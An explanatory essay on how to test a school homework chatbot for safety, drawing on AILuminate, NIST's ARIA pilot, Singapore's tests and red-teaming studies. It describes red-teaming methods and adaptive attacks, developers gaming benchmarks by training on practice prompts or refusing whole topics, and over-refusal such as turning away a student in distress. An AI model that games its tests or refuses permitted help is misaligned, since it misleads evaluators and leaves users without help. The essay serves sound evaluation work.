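The benchmark has five grades. A chatbot earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its answers break the rules, a level that no system had reached when MLCommons set it. The other grades depend on a reference score, set by the worse of the two best small, openly available models. If the reference score is a 2% failure rate, a chatbot that fails on 2.5% of prompts is "Good" and one that fails on 6% is "Poor". The grades help a buyer compare products, and the standard will rise as the reference models improve. But the schools would still have to decide whether 2.5%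 is acceptable for 13-year-olds.

MLCommons left the grades out of its paper and posts them on its website, where it can correct them. The paper does give one preliminary result on how much the choice of attacker matters. When the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. *AILuminate* has no persona for an attacker who adapts like this.

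The scoring rule is also a poor fit for the homework chatbot. It passes medical advice that has a disclaimer anywhere in the answer, so on its own it would have passed the diet advice that left its warning about eating disorders until the end.

### ARIA: three tests of the same application

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests each application in three ways in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

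NIST (2025) published the prompts and instructions. In the "model tests", the application answered a short fixed list of prompts. The meal planner's eight prompts were nearly all requests for the same Fourth of July burgers and hot dogs, with changes such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules. Field testers planned a meal of their own, sent as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. An application could break the rules by withholding permitted information or giving out prohibited information, so the tests also covered over-refusal.

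Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, report scores for three of the applications, based on experts' judgments and on answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher ones mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable:

| Application | Model test | Red teaming | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
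| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Red teaming produced the worst score for only one of the three applications, the travel planner. The television guide scored worst with people who were simply trying to use it, partly because they found its answers unhelpful and incomplete. An evaluator therefore can't assume that red teaming always gives the most pessimistic result.

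The meal planner scored more than twice as badly in its model test as in its field test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the experts spotted, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the fixed prompts may not resemble real use. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. But the overall score is the highest of the three, so a few questions about hot dogs determined it, whereas an average would have been 4.16.

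NIST says that field tests can help show "whether, how often, and for whom" an application does good or harm. Nineteen people are too few to show how often, because even if none of them had encountered a problem, the true rate could have been as high as 15%. The pilot did not aim to approve or reject products. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the evaluation plan stresses that ARIA is not a certification programme.

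### Singapore: the reasonably knowledgeable user

Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested two public-facing chatbots shortly before their release, using a method described in *Measuring What Matters*. The agency wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied common attack templates to them, which produced 33,600 harder ones. It sent them to the complete applications, including their filters and system prompts, because that is what the public would use. This method suits an evaluation that has to account for the students who like to test limits.

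With an average of 21 versions of each basic prompt, the harder set is probably worth far fewer than 33,600 independent requests.

The two chatbots responded quite differently, and the agency says the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release. It suggests that organisations use their first results as a baseline and decide how much risk they can accept, rather than recommending a pass mark. A baseline works for tracking improvement, but a developer with a bad first result starts with a low standard.

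The agency often counts a refusal as a safe answer. In its example, a company's refund chatbot should decline to discuss self-harm at all, even kindly, because the company worries about liability. By the same rule, the homework chatbot would be counted as safe for turning away a student in distress. The agency also leaves out tests that don't fit an application's purpose, so it wouldn't test a biology tutor on medical advice, even though a 15-year-old who has just learned about the thyroid may well ask the tutor about her own.

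### A plan for the homework chatbot

None of these tests would answer the schools' questions, so the evaluator writes a new one. Suppose the company has already run a trial in 40 schools and, with families' consent, supplies anonymised conversations. All the figures in this example are invented except the statistical limits, which assume independent trials:

| Group | Source of the inputs | Size of test | Pass mark | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
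|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students doing homework | Random sample of trial conversations | 6,300 conversations | 2 harmful answers or fewer | Failure rate below 0.1% |
| Students in distress | Half from trial conversations and schools' incident reports, half from clinicians | 630 conversations | 2 failures or fewer | Failure rate below 1% |
| Students testing limits | Interviews with students, tricks from forums | 200 sessions of up to ten messages | 4 failures or fewer | Failure rate below 5% |
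| A student seeking instructions for explosives | Adults with ordinary computer skills | 20 separate evenings | No successes | Success rate below 14% |
| Students with sensitive homework | Teachers of biology, history and health | 1,000 questions | 4 wrongful refusals or fewer | Refusal rate below 1% |

The last group, like the adults in the packaging tests, stops the company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question about drugs or genocide.

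The evaluator replays the real conversations with the current chatbot, much as OpenAI does before a release. The 630 conversations with students in distress must each describe a different situation to count as separate trials.

The pass marks allow a few failures because a stricter rule would reject too many good products. Suppose the chatbot fails only 0.2% of students in distress. It has an 87% chance of passing a test of 630 conversations that permits two failures. A test of 299 conversations that permits no failures would also show a rate below 1%, but the chatbot would have only a 55% chance of passing it. With an 87% chance on each of five independent tests, the chatbot would pass all of them only half the time, so the company needs to keep its failure rates well below the limits.

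The limit on the failure rate is 1% for students in distress, which is higher than the limit for students doing homework. Clinicians have to write and grade the distress conversations, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take 6,300 conversations. To make up for the higher limit, the schools add a rule about severity. The chatbot fails, whatever its other scores, if it gives usable instructions for suicide and the evaluator can reproduce the answer.

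To test whether someone could get help with explosives by spending an evening trying, the evaluator follows Kaur and has the testers attack a deliberately weakened version of the system before the real one. If they can't break the weakened version, their failure to break the real one doesn't count as a pass.

To estimate an overall failure rate, the evaluator also needs each group's share of traffic. The trial records and a student survey suggest that students in distress account for 0.5% to 2% of conversations, and students testing limits for 1% to 5%. The evaluator states in advance that the results will support the "fewer than 1 in 1,000" claim only if the overall estimate stays below 0.1% for every combination of shares in these ranges. The evaluator leaves attackers out of this estimate because their past share of traffic is a poor predictor of what they will do next.

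The evaluator also states in the plan what would change the verdict. If the company shows that the accounts had the wrong settings, the evaluator will repeat the affected tests. If the company publishes better counts of each group, the evaluator will recalculate the overall rate. If two clinicians disagree about whether an answer was harmful, a third decides, and the evaluator reports the number of disagreements. Kaur wants evaluators to register such criteria publicly before anyone decides whether to release a model, so nobody can redefine success afterwards.

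### The company objects

The chatbot passes four of the five tests:

| Group | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students doing homework | 1 harmful answer in 6,300 conversations | Pass |
| Students in distress | 9 failures in 630 | Fail |
| Students testing limits | 3 failures in 200 sessions | Pass |
| A student seeking instructions for explosives | No successes in 20 evenings | Pass |
| Students with sensitive homework | 2 wrongful refusals in 1,000 | Pass |

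In most of the nine failures, the chatbot gave sensible advice but never told the student where to find help. It gave no instructions for suicide.

The company says that real students in distress don't write like this. The evaluator can check this because it recorded the source of every conversation. Five of the failures came from the 315 conversations based on real records and four from the 315 that clinicians wrote, so the clinicians' conversations were no harder. If all nine failures had come from the clinicians' conversations, the company would have had a good argument.

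The company also had two weeks before the test to challenge individual conversations, and it challenged 60. The evaluator kept them in but also reports the results without them. The chatbot failed in 8 of the remaining 570 conversations, or 1.4%, the same rate as in the full set.

The company next argues that a homework helper isn't a counsellor, but the test didn't require it to be one. A student who mentions self-harm halfway through an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* is using the product for homework, and the chatbot passes if it responds safely and points the student to help.

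The company then says, correctly, that such conversations are rare, but the schools asked how the chatbot treats students in distress, and the answer doesn't depend on how many there are. Rarity does affect the overall rate, which the evaluator estimates at 0.04% if both groups are at the low end of their ranges and 0.12% if both are at the high end. Because the high estimate is above 0.1%, the chatbot also misses the "fewer than 1 in 1,000" claim, even though it did very well with ordinary homework. If the company showed that students testing limits make up less than about 3.8% of conversations, that estimate would fall below 0.1%. These are central estimates, and they are quite uncertain because there were few sessions.

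The company is also right that the test has not proved that the failure rate is above 1%. Nine failures in 630 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.7%. The evaluator can say only that the company hasn't shown the rate to be below 1%. Whether that is enough to keep the chatbot out of classrooms depends on who has the burden of proof, which the schools should have settled in the plan.

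### What the report should contain

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each kind of harm. Most concern statistical strength, but a few help answer the charge that a test used unrepresentative inputs. For the students in distress, the evaluator could fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Harmful advice, or no pointer to help when clinicians said it was needed; the student isn't trying to trick the chatbot |
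| Method | Fixed conversations, which the tester did not adapt to the replies |
| What counts as one trial | One conversation about one situation |
| Failures and trials | 9 of 630 |
| Distance from real use | Similarity to trial conversations with students in distress, measured separately from similarity to ordinary homework |
| Effect of wording | The result changed in 4 of 100 situations when the evaluator reworded them |
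| Claim the test supports | A failure rate below 2.7%, but not below 1% |

The template has no field for who wrote the inputs, which the evaluator should add.

Developers rarely publish even basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Feffer and colleagues found a similar lack of standards in the six exercises they studied. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no team disclosed the full cost of its exercise. They recommend that reports also name important risks the team knew about but did not test. For the homework chatbot, those risks might involve students who write in a language other than English.

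### Who should choose the inputs?

The developer knows more than anyone about what people type, but it also wants to sell the product. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems, but they disclosed so little that outsiders often couldn't tell. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a conflict of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team can recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

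Paying outsiders doesn't remove the conflict. Red teamers who work under contract usually sign confidentiality agreements. Singh and colleagues heard that some chose not to tell the company about a safety problem, because reporting it could have stopped them from discussing it in public later. One interviewee suggested that governments and foundations should share the cost of testing, so that red teamers don't depend on the companies they test.

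Campaigners have the opposite incentive, since shocking answers attract more attention than dull ones. Looking for shocking answers does no harm if they claim only that the chatbot can produce them. If they publish a percentage, they should show that they fixed the prompts in advance and reported all the results.

A regulator can impose one test on everybody, but the packaging rules took 15 years to change, and public bodies also face pressure. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of the ARIA programme, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which appears to describe the same event, identifies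 the organisers' partner only as an "undisclosed" part of the US government.

The people most affected by an AI system seldom get to choose the test inputs. Kennedy and colleagues argue for opening red teaming to the public, because in-house teams lack diversity and tend to use the developer's own categories of harm. They let any US resident aged 18 or over join an online exercise linked to the ARIA pilot, and 457 people enrolled. The age limit would have excluded every intended user of the homework chatbot. Singh and colleagues add that the public usually gets to test systems only after they are finished, when it is too late to influence what the developer builds.

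Ordinary people notice things that experts miss. At a public event, a community college student found a fault in a model when she asked about her small home town in India and got a generic reply. But some professionals told Singh and colleagues that organisers undervalue technical skill and recruit people "off the street". Whether technical skill matters more than ordinary experience depends on the claim being tested. Evaluators need technical skill to find out whether an attacker can get past a filter, but they need people familiar with 14-year-olds to learn how one hints that something is wrong.

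How testers are paid also affects the inputs they write. When Anthropic hired online workers to attack a model, some wrote one template for requesting insults and changed a word or two each time, which let them finish more tasks and earn more. Paying by the hour gives testers less reason to do this.

For the homework chatbot, it makes sense to divide the choices among several groups. The company supplies the counts and can challenge inputs but can't remove them. Teenagers, clinicians and teachers suggest what students might write, and the teenagers never see the chatbot's answers. The evaluator draws the final sample at random from these suggestions, which makes it harder to favour prompts the chatbot is likely to fail. The schools set the pass marks because they have to answer to parents if something goes wrong. This arrangement still depends on the company giving honest counts.

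### Should the test be public?

A fixed public test has several advantages. Anyone can repeat it, every company faces the same inputs, and critics can read each prompt and say what is wrong with it. Companies also know in advance what they have to achieve.

The main drawback of a public test is that developers can train their models on it. A manufacturer that designs a bottle cap to pass the packaging test ends up with a cap that children find hard to open, but a chatbot that has learned to refuse 630 particular messages may still fail on others. Public tests also go out of date as people find new ways to trick models.

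*AILuminate* is a compromise between publishing test prompts and keeping them secret. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts, provides the rest on request and keeps the official set secret, with spare prompts to rotate in. It also keeps the details of its automated judge secret, because a developer could otherwise use a copy to filter out every answer that the judge would mark down. As a result, outsiders have to trust MLCommons about most of the test.

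MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so a chatbot should score about the same on both. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of the practice prompts and 1% of the official ones. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance, and the most likely explanation would be that the developer had trained the chatbot on the practice set. The comparison would not reveal whether a developer had taught the chatbot to refuse whole topics, because that would improve both scores. MLCommons discourages this and may exclude a system for it, but asking the chatbot harmless questions on the same topics would be a more direct check.

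Hidden inputs are also hard to keep secret. An evaluator who tests a chatbot through the developer's servers has to send it the prompts, and the developer could record them, so it is safest to assume that a hidden set stays hidden for only one use.

The evaluator of the homework chatbot could therefore publish the plan and some examples, but keep the prompts private until the test is over. Clinicians and students would prepare 1,260 conversations about distress, and the evaluator would test the chatbot on a random half. When the company says it has fixed the nine failures, the evaluator can use the other half to check whether the company fixed the underlying problem or just those nine answers. The evaluator can then publish both halves and commission new conversations for the next round.

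The schools also need to know when the result expires. Under MLCommons' rules, a company that adds a new system prompt to a tested system must present it as untested. Repeating every test after each small change would be expensive, and one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team does red teaming only for major releases. The schools could require the full test whenever the company changes the underlying model, and only the distress test whenever it changes the system prompt or filters.
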